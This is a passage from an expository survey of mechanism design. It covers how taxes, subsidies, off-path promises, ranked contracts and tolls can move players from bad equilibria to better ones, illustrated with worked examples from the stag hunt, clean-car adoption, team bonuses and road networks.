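*Green transitions* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2025) applies the same reasoning to climate policy. In one example, consumers choose between clean and dirty cars, and their taste for clean cars grows steeply as the clean share rises from 40 to 60 percent. Given the harm from emissions, the Pigouvian tax on dirty cars is 20 percent. At that rate the market has a mostly dirty equilibrium and a mostly clean one, and a market that starts out dirty stays dirty.

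If the government raises the tax on dirty cars, sales of clean cars grow slowly until the rate reaches about 31 percent. At that point the dirty equilibrium disappears and the market shifts to the clean one. The government can then return the tax to 20 percent, the best rate in either equilibrium. It could also keep the tax at 20 percent and subsidize clean cars by about 9 percent until the market has shifted.

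Imitation among consumers therefore lowers the tax a government needs for a modest cut in emissions, because each buyer who switches leads others to switch. But it raises the tax needed to leave the dirty equilibrium.

Because cars last for years, a shift to clean cars can also stall. In van der Ploeg and Venables's model, where cars wear out and are replaced, clean cars can spread for a while and then stop, because sales only replace the clean cars that people scrap. In their example, a 10 percent tax on dirty cars removes this stalling point. If buyers look ahead, then for some starting shares of clean cars the market becomes clean or dirty depending on which they expect, so the government also has to convince them that the transition will go through.

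Dhami and Zeppini (2024), in *Green Technology Adoption under Uncertainty, Increasing Returns, and Complex Adaptive Dynamics*, likewise find that a subsidy for clean technology can decline over time and end once enough firms have switched. But political and legal limits on taxes may rule out a rate high enough to make firms switch. A poor country may also be unable to afford the subsidy, and Dhami and Zeppini propose an international fund to help.

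### Taxing both choices

A planner may be unable to favor one technology over another, for instance because the users are spread over many countries. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, propose a temporary tax on the earnings from both. For players who always choose the best option, such a tax changes nothing, because it only rescales payoffs. But their players also experiment. In a steady state, the shares $x$ on the wasteful technology and $1-x$ on the better one satisfy

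$$\frac{x}{1-x} = e^{(u_W - u_S)/T}$$

where $u_W$ and $u_S$ are the payoffs from the wasteful and the better technology, and $T$ measures how much people experiment. A tax that takes half of all earnings halves the difference $u_W - u_S$, which has the same effect as doubling $T$. With a tax of 99 percent, people would choose almost at random.

As the tax rises, more people try the better technology, and at a critical rate the wasteful equilibrium disappears. In one example, the share of people using the wasteful technology falls from 69 percent just before this point to 15 percent just after it. When the planner then removes the tax, the population moves the rest of the way to the better technology and stays there. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the method still works if the model of how people learn is somewhat wrong.

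The idea builds on *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017), which shows that a temporary change of this kind can move two players to their best equilibrium. The loss then matches the price of stability instead of the price of anarchy. In the paper's example, the players start near an equilibrium worth 5 to the first and 4 to the second. The planner makes the first player experiment more for a while, which moves them near an equilibrium worth 10 and 2. The total rises from 9 to 12, but the second player's payoff halves.

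Heavy experimenting moves a population toward an even split, so the method depends on which choice earns more there. In the model of Leonardos and colleagues, the wasteful technology earns less at an even split because it has an extra cost and no more users than its rival. In the stag hunt, hare earns 3 at an even split and stag only 2, so a temporary tax on both would move a population of stag hunters to hare. The planner can treat both choices alike but must still know that the better one is also risk dominant.

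### Finding the tipping point

In the examples so far, the planner knows the rate at which the bad equilibrium disappears. Van der Ploeg and Venables also consider a government that has only a rough idea. It chooses a clean-car subsidy $s$, where 1 means no subsidy, to maximize

$$F(s)\,\Delta U - c\,(s-1)^2$$

Here $F(s)$ is the probability that the subsidy causes the switch, $\Delta U$ is the gain from switching and the last term is the loss from distorting people's choices in the meantime. Suppose the government's best guess is that the switch happens at a subsidy of 1.5. If it is fairly sure, it should choose 1.55 to be on the safe side. If it is less sure, it should choose 1.6. But beyond a certain degree of uncertainty, the best subsidy drops to 1.2 because a large one is no longer worth the risk. Van der Ploeg and Venables add that the switch depends on how many clean cars are on the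 road, so a government could reduce the uncertainty by regulating quantities directly.

Real tipping points are hard to locate. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on abrupt change, describes attempts to find the share of Black residents at which white residents left American neighborhoods. Early studies found no universal threshold. Later ones found thresholds that differed between cities and were associated with different factors over the decades. The review also reports criticism that researchers use the term "tipping point" too freely.

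There is good evidence that people copy one another. The same review reports that in California, one more household with solar panels raises the probability of a further installation by close to a percentage point. But a market has two equilibria only if imitation is very strong, and van der Ploeg and Venables concede that there is little or no evidence of feedback strong enough for small interventions to have outsized effects. A market with only one equilibrium returns to it after a temporary tax ends.

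A group's history does seem to keep it in an equilibrium, though perhaps less firmly than researchers used to think. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports a stag hunt experiment that randomly assigned groups good or bad histories. Precedent mattered, but less than in studies that compared groups that had made their own histories, partly because people with different attitudes to risk create different histories. This weakens the case for a big push, since groups may escape a bad equilibrium more easily than expected, and it also makes the good equilibrium less secure once the push ends.

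A planner may also push players toward the wrong outcome. Heijmans gives the example of Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy, who favored light water reactors. These came to dominate nuclear power, although two alternatives he knew of now appear to have been better. Heijmans therefore advises moderation when the planner is unsure which outcome is efficient, because a payment large enough to make one choice dominant leads people to choose it even if it turns out to be worse.

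Van der Ploeg and Venables warn that lobbies may capture the choice of which technology a temporary policy supports, and that those who benefit will resist when the support ends. They suggest announcing the end date in advance. They also note that big-push policies in poor countries, which rest on the same idea, have not always succeeded.

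## Paying players from a budget

Many planners cannot tax anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention a broker who wants to influence an auction that someone else runs but cannot change its rules or fine the bidders. Such a planner can still offer money, and with off-path promises the offer may cost little or nothing.

### Promises that cost nothing

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the planner promises each player a payment of zero or more for every combination of choices. It picks these payments so that each player's part in the desired outcome becomes a dominant strategy, and it then owes only the sums it promised for that outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz call the method $k$-implementation, where $k$ is the most the planner has to pay.

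In one example, two people, A and B, each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A person who is a provider's only user gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, it runs at half speed and each gets half as much.

| No promises | B: fast | B: slow |
|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| A: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Both outcomes in which the players choose different providers are equilibria, but neither choice is dominant, and if both choose the fast provider, each gets 3. Suppose the planner wants A on the fast provider and B on the slow one. It promises to pay A 10 if both choose fast, and B 10 if both choose slow.

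| With promises | B: fast | B: slow |
|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| A: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Now fast is dominant for A, who gets 13 instead of 4 if B chooses fast and 6 instead of 2 if B chooses slow. Slow is dominant for B, who gets 4 instead of 3 if A chooses fast and 12 instead of 6 if A chooses slow. A therefore chooses fast and B chooses slow, and the planner pays nothing because it made only off-path promises, which offered money only if both made the same choice.

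Promises of 1 to A and 4 to B would be enough and also safer. With promises of 10, A and B could agree to both choose fast, collect 16 in total instead of 10, and share the money. With the smaller promises, they would get at most 8 in total by choosing the same provider.

### What an outcome costs

Let $z$ be the outcome that the planner wants. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest cost of making every player's part in it dominant is

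$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big)$$

The planner pays each player the most that player could gain by deviating from $z$ while the others stick to it, or nothing if no deviation is profitable. If it paid less, the player would prefer to deviate. It need not pay more, because every other reason to deviate arises in outcomes that will not occur, and promising payments in those outcomes costs the planner nothing.

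Splitting up therefore costs the planner 0. If the planner wanted both people on the fast provider, each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one, so the cost would be 2. If it wanted both on the slow provider, each could gain 4 by moving, so the cost would be 8.

A planner can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, so the planner only has to promise more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then yields 4 against a stag hunter and more than 3 against a hare hunter, while hunting hare always yields 3. Both players therefore hunt stag, and the planner pays nothing because neither hunts alone. An ordinary subsidy for stag hunting would also have to exceed 3 to make stag dominant, but it would cost more than 6 in total because both hunters would collect it.

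Promises can also move players into a bad equilibrium at no cost. Someone who profits from hare hunting could promise more than 1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Hare would then be dominant, so both players would hunt hare and the promise would never have to be paid.

Off-path promises hardly help in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 2 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so the planner has to pay a total of 4. A plain subsidy of slightly more than 2 for each player who cooperates costs only slightly more than 4. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* points out that, in general, free promises can only select one of a game's existing equilibria. A planner who wants an outcome better than the best equilibrium has to spend money, at least 1 in the paper's example.

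When A and B randomize over the two providers in equilibrium, each chooses fast four times out of five, so they often end up with the same one and expect a payoff of only 3.6 each. A planner could instead toss a coin to decide who should get the fast provider and then make the matching promises, which would raise each player's expected payoff to 5 at no cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a planner with a random device can implement any randomized equilibrium for free. The same is true of any correlated equilibrium, in which players follow signals from a shared random source and nobody gains by ignoring their own signal.

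### What the planner needs

The planner must see what each player chose. Suppose a village sees only whether the hunters caught a stag, and pays each of them $w$ when they didn't. A hunter whose partner hunts hare gets $w$ either way, and so still prefers hare. A hunter whose partner hunts stag gets $3+w$ from hare and 4 from stag, so if $w$ is above 1, both hunting stag is no longer an equilibrium.

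Players must also believe the promise. If hunters think there is only a 50 percent chance that the planner will pay, the planner has to promise more than 6 instead of more than 3. Hunters cannot learn from experience whether the planner would pay, because it never has to pay anyone when its promises work.

*Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* points out that the planner must have the full sum available when it makes the promise, even if it knows that it will never spend it. With two stag hunters, the reserve is slightly more than 3, because at most one of them can hunt stag alone. If the stag takes eleven hunters, up to ten could hunt it and fail, so the planner needs more than 30. A planner with several such projects would have to hold a reserve for each, unless it was sure that they would not all fail together.

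Finally, the planner has to know the payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when players have private information, free implementation is impossible in general. They prove an exception for certain equilibria of auctions that use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

### When several outcomes will do

A planner can pay less if it accepts any of several good outcomes. Suppose two children each show one side of a penny, and one wins a coin from the other if the sides match and loses one if they don't. In every outcome, the loser would have done 2 coins better by showing the other side, so the planner must pay 2 coins to implement any particular outcome, but nothing if it accepts all four.

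Now suppose that each child can also cheat, and the planner wants only to prevent that. The planner must decide whether to make cheating worse than heads or worse than tails. This is easy with one unwanted strategy and two acceptable ones. But if a player has ten of each, there are ten billion ways, for that player alone, to match every unwanted strategy with an acceptable one that dominates it. If the planner wants a single outcome, there is no choice to make, because each player has only one acceptable strategy.

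In *Game Implementation*, Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) trace most of the difficulty to this matching problem. They prove that finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed that their problem was NP-hard, but other researchers found an error in the proof in 2011. A correct proof for six players appeared in 2016, along with one for two players who can randomize. Both required a positive budget.

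Monderer and Tennenholtz also offered a fast method for a variant in which the planner must keep all the acceptable strategies undominated, but it does not always find the cheapest promises. Chen and colleagues prove that this variant, too, is NP-hard for two players. With many players, the original problem remains NP-hard even if each player has only two strategies and is affected by only three other players. Chen and colleagues give a fast method for the variant that works for a large class of games with few players and few strategies.

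They also describe which sets of strategies a planner can implement for free. The strategies in such a set support one another, much as the choices in an equilibrium do. Chen and colleagues suggest morality as an example.

### Paying players in sequence

Off-path promises make one player's payment depend on what the others do, but many contracts are simpler and pay each person only for their own choice. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives an example with two people who can join a project. Each loses 2 by joining alone and 1 if both join. Paying each person 1 for joining makes it an equilibrium for both to join, but if neither expects the other to join, neither will.

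To rule out the bad equilibrium, the planner can pay one of them 2, or a little more to break the tie, so that this person joins whatever the other does. The other then knows they will not be alone and joins for 1, which brings the total to 3. The planner could instead pay each of them 1 if both join and promise 2 to anyone who joins alone. That off-path promise never has to be paid, so the total is 2.

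In the stag hunt, the planner would pay only A to hunt stag, just as it could tax only A for hunting hare. This would cost slightly more than 3, while the off-path promise costs nothing and a subsidy that makes stag dominant for both players costs more than 6.

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) developed this method, known as divide and conquer, for any number of players. The planner ranks the players and pays each one just enough to make joining worthwhile if everyone ranked higher joins and nobody ranked lower does. The first player joins regardless of what the others do, the second joins because the first does, and so on. If each player is more willing to join when others do, no other scheme with payments of this kind guarantees full participation at a lower cost.

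If players are less willing to join when others do, the planner does not need to rank them. Halac notes that in this case the lowest payments that make full participation an equilibrium also make it the only equilibrium, because a player who doubts that the others will join is even more willing to join.

### Unequal pay for identical players

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2003) applied the same logic to teams and found that the cheapest reliable scheme may have to pay identical workers differently. In his model, a project consists of several tasks, each with its own worker, and succeeds only if every task does. The employer cannot see who works hard, so it pays each worker a bonus only if the project succeeds.

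Suppose a project succeeds only if each of three workers succeeds at a task. Working hard costs a worker 1 and guarantees that the worker's task succeeds, while a shirker's task succeeds half the time. If each worker gets a bonus of 2 when the project succeeds, all three working hard is an equilibrium, because a worker who shirked would save 1 but lose 1 in expected bonus. All three shirking is also an equilibrium. The project then succeeds with probability 1/8, and one worker switching to hard work would raise that only to 1/4, adding 1/4 to that worker's expected bonus at a cost of 1.

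To rule this out, the employer ranks the workers.

| Worker | Others certain to work | Chance of success if this worker shirks | Chance if this worker works | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

With each bonus, the increase in the chance of success is worth exactly the effort, so the employer again adds a little to break ties. The bonuses total 14. Equal bonuses with the same guarantee would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total, because someone must be willing to work when nobody else does.

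Tiny differences between workers determine who gets the largest bonus. In a 2024 lecture of the same title, Winter considers workers whose effort costs 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so the first worker earns about four times as much as the third because of a 0.002 percent difference in cost. Pay is this unequal when each additional worker who makes an effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before, as in the table, where the increases are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Workers who can easily replace one another do not need such different bonuses.

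The extra expense depends on how well the workers can coordinate. If they can agree as a group to work hard, equal bonuses of 2 are enough, because all three prefer everyone working to everyone shirking. The employer therefore pays the other 8 to remove each worker's doubt about whether the rest will work. Winter also shows that the employer can pay less if workers act one after another.

### Whom to pay first

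When players differ, the total a planner must pay depends on the order in which it recruits them. The first player accepts without counting on the others, so the planner must cover everything this player would lose by joining alone. It therefore makes sense to start with someone who gains little from others joining. Suppose a celebrity and a fan would each lose 10 by joining a social network alone. The celebrity would value the fan's presence at 1, and the fan would value the celebrity's at 8. If the planner recruits the celebrity first, it pays the celebrity 10 and the fan 2, for a total of 12, compared with 19 if it recruits the fan first.

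Halac's example from finance has the awkward result that richer investors get better terms. One investor has 20 and another has 10. Both can earn 10 percent elsewhere, and the project's chance of success is the amount invested divided by 30. The firm promises a return that it pays only if the project succeeds. If it secures the large investor first, it must offer that investor 15 percent and the small one 10 percent, for a total promised return of 4. If it secures the small investor first, it must offer that investor 30 percent and the large one 10 percent, for a total of 5.

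Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds the best order in which to pay players in a large class of games. Selfish drivers on a road network together minimize a single function, called a potential, and many other games have a similar function. In a weighted potential game, when a player changes their choice, their payoff changes by the change in the potential times a weight, which may differ between players. Chan proves that, under some further conditions, the planner should pay players in order of increasing weight.

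In a network, a player's weight is how much they value contact with others divided by how much others value contact with them. The planner should therefore start with people such as a celebrity, whom others value contacting more than the celebrity values contacting them. The number of contacts someone has makes no difference, because a person at the center of a network benefits many others but also benefits from all of them, and the two effects cancel out. For a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute, the planner should start with those who value the good least, however important their contributions are.

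Chan argues that payments like Segal's, which protect the planner against the worst equilibrium, remain the best for less pessimistic planners, including one who expects the outcome with the highest potential. In games with two players and two choices, that outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a planner who guards against the worst equilibrium and can charge as well as pay gives A 3 to hunt stag and charges B 1 for joining. B accepts because hunting stag with a partner earns 1 more than hunting hare. The net cost is 2, apart from small sums to break ties. A planner who trusts the hunters to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium would pay each of them 1, as in Heijmans's scheme, which also comes to 2.

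A planner who can't charge anyone loses this advantage and pays 3 instead of 2. Chan also gives an example in which a more optimistic planner would do better with different payments.

### Getting the guarantee without unequal pay

In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2026) proposes a way to pay identical workers equally at the lowest possible cost. Suppose effort costs each of two workers 200. The project succeeds for certain if both work, one time in three if one shirks, and one time in nine if both do. Before they start, the first worker publicly chooses between two contracts. Under "collaborate", each worker gets 303 if the project succeeds. Under "monopolize", the first worker gets 906 if it succeeds and the second gets nothing.

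If the first worker monopolizes, the second has no reason to work, but the first can still work alone and expect 906/3 − 200 = 102. If the first worker collaborates and then shirks, the expected payoff is at most 303/3 = 101, which is less than monopolizing would have given. A first worker who collaborates must therefore intend to work. The second worker can infer this and works too, expecting 103 instead of 101. The first worker then expects 103 from collaborating, which is more than the 102 from monopolizing.

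With three workers, Yuan's scheme pays each slightly more than 300, for a total of about 900. Two of them choose a contract. If both monopolized, only the higher-ranked one would get the large bonus of about 2,700, but that outcome does not occur. If the third worker also faces a cost of 200 and the same chances of success apply, Winter's ranking would require bonuses of 2,700, 900 and 300, or 3,900 in all.

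The saving requires stronger assumptions about how people think. Monderer and Tennenholtz's players only have to recognize that one option is never better than another and sometimes worse. Yuan's players must also work out what a colleague intends from an offer that the colleague turned down. The two-worker game has another equilibrium, in which the first worker monopolizes and would shirk after collaborating. Yuan rules it out by assuming that players repeatedly discard dominated strategies. The margins are also small, since the first worker's options are worth 103, 102 and 101. An employer could widen them by paying more. For example, a bonus of 360 for collaborating would make working worth 160 and shirking 120.

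Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, reports that if the firm can also choose how the workers' efforts combine to produce success, its best scheme treats identical workers alike.

The employer could also keep bonuses secret, but then each worker has to guess what the others have been offered. Yuan notes that secret bonuses can remove unequal pay in some models, though workers may be unable to check their own terms until the work is done. In divide and conquer, the second player accepts a low payment because of the generous offer to the first. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are private and players who receive an unexpected offer don't change their beliefs about the others' offers.

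*Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) also considers a planner who can pay one player but not the other, such as a government that can subsidize a domestic firm but cannot tax its foreign rival. Each firm produces less when it expects the other to produce more. If the planner could pay both firms, it would not have to worry about a second equilibrium in this setting. When it can pay only the domestic firm, there may be a second equilibrium in which that firm produces little because it expects strong competition, and the rival produces a lot in response. To rule this out, the planner may have to offer payments for output levels between the current one and its target, even though it does not want the firm to choose them.

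### Players who learn over many rounds

So far, players have understood the planner's offer at once and acted on it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies players who repeat a game many times and learn from experience. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round. The only assumption about how players learn is that their average regret per round falls toward zero, as it does under many standard learning algorithms. The planner knows the game and how fast regret falls, and can pay players after each round.

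In this setting, no fixed total budget is enough to guarantee that players move to a better equilibrium. Suppose two players can coordinate on A or on B, where B is better and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They are used to playing A. To disturb this equilibrium, the planner has to offer more than half a unit for playing something other than A. The players can take the money and return to A in the next round. A planner with a budget of 100 can do this at most 200 times, and after that the players stay with A forever. Their average regret still falls to zero, because A is each player's best reply when the other plays A.

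The temporary taxes that van der Ploeg and Venables describe can work because the consumers in their model stay with clean cars once the market has shifted. Learners with low regret, however, may not stay where the planner puts them. While they are still learning, they also reach outcomes that the planner hoped would never occur, and it then has to make the payments it promised for those outcomes.

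The planner can still make the average payment as small as it likes, given enough rounds. Zhang and colleagues start from Monderer and Tennenholtz's free promises and add a small bonus $\alpha$. In every round, a player who makes the target choice receives

- $\alpha$ if all the others make their target choices too, and
- $1+\alpha$ if somebody else does not.

A player who does not make the target choice receives no payment. Since payoffs never differ by more than 1, the larger payment covers any loss caused by the others' deviations. The target choice is therefore better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$ in every round. Without the bonus, it could tie with another choice, and learners might never settle on it.

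The bonus also limits how often players can miss the target. Each miss adds at least $\alpha$ to a player's regret. If total regret after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt T$, as it is for common algorithms, a player can miss at most about $\sqrt T/\alpha$ times, which is a share $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$ of all rounds. Leaving out constants that depend on the game, the planner's average payment is then at most

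$$\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

A large bonus is expensive, and a small one leads to more misses and more payments of $1+\alpha$. The best compromise is $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$. Both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. They are around 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and around 0.01 after 100 million. Over the same range, total payments grow from around 1,000 to around a million.

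Temporary payments work only if the target is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner would have to pay 4 in every round for as long as it wanted cooperation.

### When the planner sees only the play

In a game with several moves, the planner may see what players did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. A poker player who folds early does not reveal how they would have played the last card. If the planner can observe complete strategies, the results above carry over to such games, with a fixed limit on the payment per round. If it sees only the moves players make, no fixed limit works for every game.

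Zhang and colleagues prove this with an $n$-player version of the stag hunt. In most rounds, one randomly chosen player moves alone and gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. In the rest, the players move in turn, starting with a random player. If everyone chooses stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one player chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. Players do not know which kind of round they are in when they choose.

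Suppose there are 100 players and everyone chooses hare. The planner could pay for stag whenever a player moves alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. To avoid this, it can pay players only when they start a group hunt with stag and the next player chooses hare. Each player gets that opportunity a hundredth as often as they play a round alone. Switching to stag loses a player 1/2 in each round alone, so the bonus must exceed 50, in a game where the highest payoff is 1. The required bonus grows with the number of players, and any fixed limit on it is too low when there are enough players.

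The planner can succeed if it is allowed to raise the limit in proportion to $T^{1/8}$ as the game goes on. The average payment and the distance from the target then fall much more slowly, as $T^{-1/8}$, and are around 0.1 instead of 0.01 after 100 million rounds. In games where all players choose once and at the same time, the planner sees every choice by watching the play, so the faster rate applies.

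If the best equilibrium requires players to randomize, payments alone may fail. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which the planner cannot steer players to such an equilibrium unless it also recommends actions to them. With recommendations, the planner can reach a much wider range of equilibria, including correlated ones, at the same rates as before. It can also start without knowing which equilibrium is best and learn this while steering. In this case, if it observes complete strategies, the average payment and the distance from the target fall as $T^{-1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the planner can also learn the best equilibrium while steering in games with several moves when it observes only the actions played.

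## What taxes and subsidies cost

In the prisoner's dilemma, a tax just large enough to secure cooperation collects nothing, while a subsidy of the same size costs the planner slightly more than 4 per round. That is about as much as the players gain from cooperating, which raises their total payoff from 2 to 6.

If the planner could raise and pay out money for free, the 4 would be a transfer with no loss to society. In practice, budgets are limited and raising money causes some loss.

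### Threats that can be used again

A planner who relies on penalties may not need to be able to fine everyone. Suppose it can collect only one fine per round, of slightly more than 2. It announces that it will fine A if A defects, and that it will fine B only if A cooperates and B defects. A then cooperates whatever B does. B can predict this and cooperates too. Since the planner doesn't have to collect the fine from A, it can use the same fine to deter B. It can't reuse a subsidy this way, because it has to pay the subsidy to a player who earns it.

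Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, show that the same logic works for any number of players. In their extreme example, a dictator with a single bullet rules the whole world because each person in turn would rather obey than be shot. The effect helps explain how a country of 300 million people can enforce its laws with relatively few prison cells, as long as some cells are empty.

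A single fine can move several players only if they know the order in which the planner will check them and cannot act together. Suppose a town wants two factories to install filters that cost 90 each, and it can impose one fine of 100. If it announces that it will check them in order and fine the first that refuses, both install filters and spend 180 between them. But if they agreed to refuse and split the fine, they would pay only 50 each. When factories can make such deals, the town needs fines totaling 180, the same amount it would need in rewards.

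Reusable threats are also easier to abuse. A criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting can collect $90 from its owner today and come back for another $90 tomorrow. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest add that people who foresee such exploitation may avoid otherwise profitable deals with anyone who could threaten them.

A planner can make a subsidy budget go further by checking fewer people and paying each of them more. Suppose ten people each have a 10 percent chance of being checked, and anyone who passes a check gets a $1 million bonus. If the planner draws a separate lot for each person, it needs $10 million in reserve, because all ten might be checked and pass. If it always draws exactly one name, it needs only $1 million. Average spending is the same in both cases.

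### When rewards are still better

Penalties work best when everyone can comply at a similar cost and the planner knows that cost. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, describe two situations in which rewards work better.

Sometimes the planner cannot tell who ought to comply. Suppose an action is worth 100 to society and costs one person 90 and another 110. Only the first should act, and either a reward or a fine of 100 achieves this. But the fine makes the second person pay 100 even though they were right not to act, and collecting it takes effort. Copyright, which rewards songwriters, is a more realistic case. Nobody knows in advance who can write good songs, and a fine for not writing any would fall on almost everyone.

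In the other situation, the planner needs much more from some people than from others, such as the few families whose land lies in the path of a highway. If the planner used fines, those families would bear the whole cost. Adjusting the fine to each person would not prevent this, because someone who does a job that costs them 90 to avoid a fine ends up 90 poorer whether the fine was 91 or 200. A reward of 91 for the same job would leave them 1 better off.

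De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that both situations become more common as people specialize, and that this may be why modern states use more rewards, such as paying volunteers to be soldiers instead of conscripting people.

Administrative costs can also favor rewards. The planner processes a reward for each person who complies, or a fine for each person who does not. If each costs the same to process, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of the people comply. If 90 percent comply, rewards are cheaper only if processing one costs less than a ninth as much as processing a fine. Under Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's formula in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, this threshold rises to about two ninths if the planner misjudges one in ten of those who comply and one in ten of those who do not, because it then also fines many who complied.

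### Tolls that drivers pay

Unlike the tax on defecting, most road tolls collect money even when they work perfectly. On Pigou's two roads, the efficient toll shortens the average trip by a quarter of an hour, but drivers also pay tolls worth a quarter of an hour on average, so nobody is better off without a refund.

Paying drivers the money equivalent of half an hour to take the slow road produces the same traffic. Each driver's cost, counting time and money, is then only 1/2, but the subsidy costs 1/4 per driver. If the drivers fund it equally, each driver's cost rises to 3/4, the same as under a toll with an equal refund.

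The revenue can be much larger than in this example. If the fast road takes $x^{10}$ hours, the right toll saves drivers an average of 43 minutes, and the average charge is also worth 43 minutes of their time.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, consider a planner who cannot refund tolls. Refunds may be too expensive to organize, or the toll may be waiting time rather than money. They prove that if delays rise linearly with traffic, marginal cost tolls never reduce the sum of delay and tolls.

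The proof is short. On a road with delay $ax+b$, the marginal cost toll is $ax$, so each driver bears

$$2ax + b$$

If half the drivers are removed from every road in the equilibrium without tolls and the tolls are then introduced, each remaining driver bears $2a(x/2)+b = ax+b$, the same as before. With tolls, half the traffic therefore costs each driver as much as all of it does without tolls. Adding drivers between the same two places never lowers the cost of the trip in equilibrium, so when the other half returns, each driver bears at least as much as without tolls.

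Tolls can leave drivers worse off. If there is only one road and it takes $x$ hours when the amount of traffic is $x$, a marginal cost toll changes nobody's route and doubles each driver's total cost, counting both time and the toll.

In Braess's network, marginal cost tolls save each driver half an hour but take the equivalent of half an hour in payment, so each driver's total of time and tolls stays at two hours. A toll on the new connecting road alone helps drivers even without a refund. If that toll is worth at least half an hour, nobody uses the road or pays the toll, and each trip takes an hour and a half.

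A toll high enough to keep every driver off a road has the same effect as closing it. Cole and colleagues prove that when the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, closing the right roads always works as well as the best tolls, and neither can reduce drivers' costs, counting both delay and tolls, by more than a quarter. When delays are not linear, tolls can do much better than closures. They construct networks with $n$ junctions in which the right tolls bring each driver's cost down to 1, while the best closures leave it at $n/2$ or more.

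Even with linear delays, it is NP-hard to find tolls that guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible, and charging no tolls already guarantees a factor of 4/3.

Some schemes tax some players to subsidize others, like the variant of Sandholm's tolls in which drivers on the fast road pay those on the slow one. *Mechanism Design for Efficient Nash Equilibrium in Oligopolistic Markets* (Lin, Wang and You, 2021) describes one for markets with a few large suppliers, such as electricity markets. Each firm receives a payment that grows with its own sales and pays a charge that does not depend on its own bid, and so does not affect its choices. The planner can therefore set the charge to make total charges equal total payments, but the right level depends on the firms' production costs, which the planner does not know. For any given charge, firms with a large enough share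 of sales receive money overall, and smaller ones pay.

### Raising the money for a subsidy

A government usually pays for subsidies with other taxes, which change how much people work, buy and invest. The marginal cost of public funds is the cost to society of raising one more unit of revenue. Johansson and Kriström (2025) note in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* that it would be exactly one in a perfect market economy. Real taxes distort choices, so economists who study public spending often use a higher figure, according to Bastani (2024) in *The marginal value of public funds*.

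The cost depends on the tax. Broad American tariffs at their summer 2025 levels, for example, would cause efficiency losses equal to nearly a third of the revenue they raise, bringing the total cost to about $1.30 per dollar raised. The last dollar raised normally costs more than this average. Some economists dispute that it should cost more than a dollar. Bas Jacobs argued in 2018 that it costs one dollar when the government has chosen its taxes optimally, because the distortion from the last dollar then matches the value of the redistribution it pays for.

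If raising one unit of revenue costs society 1.3 units, the subsidy of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma has a net cost of 1.2, which reduces the gain from 4 to 2.8. If raising each unit cost 2, the net cost would be 4 and there would be no gain.

On Pigou's roads, expensive revenue also changes how large the subsidy should be. A subsidy worth $s$ hours leads a share $s$ of the drivers to take the slow road, so the subsidy costs $s^2$ and the total delay is $1-s+s^2$. If each unit of revenue costs $\lambda$, the social cost including the damage from raising the money is

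$$1 - s + s^2 + (\lambda-1)s^2 = 1 - s + \lambda s^2$$

The social cost is lowest when $s = 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1.3$, the best subsidy is about 0.38 hours instead of 0.5, and the social cost is about 0.81 instead of 0.75. A toll of half an hour raises 0.25 per driver. If the government uses this to reduce other taxes that cost 1.3 per unit raised, it saves another 0.075, and the social cost falls to 0.675. The toll's advantage over the subsidy is therefore larger than the cost of funding the subsidy.

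### Paying the wrong people

A planner who subsidizes an action usually pays some people who would have taken it anyway. Suppose 80 people plan to buy a clean car, and a subsidy of $1,000 persuades another 20. The planner spends $100,000, or $5,000 for each additional car, and $80,000 of that goes to the first 80 buyers. Because this $80,000 is a transfer, society loses only the cost of raising it, but a planner with a fixed budget gets only one additional car for every five it subsidizes.

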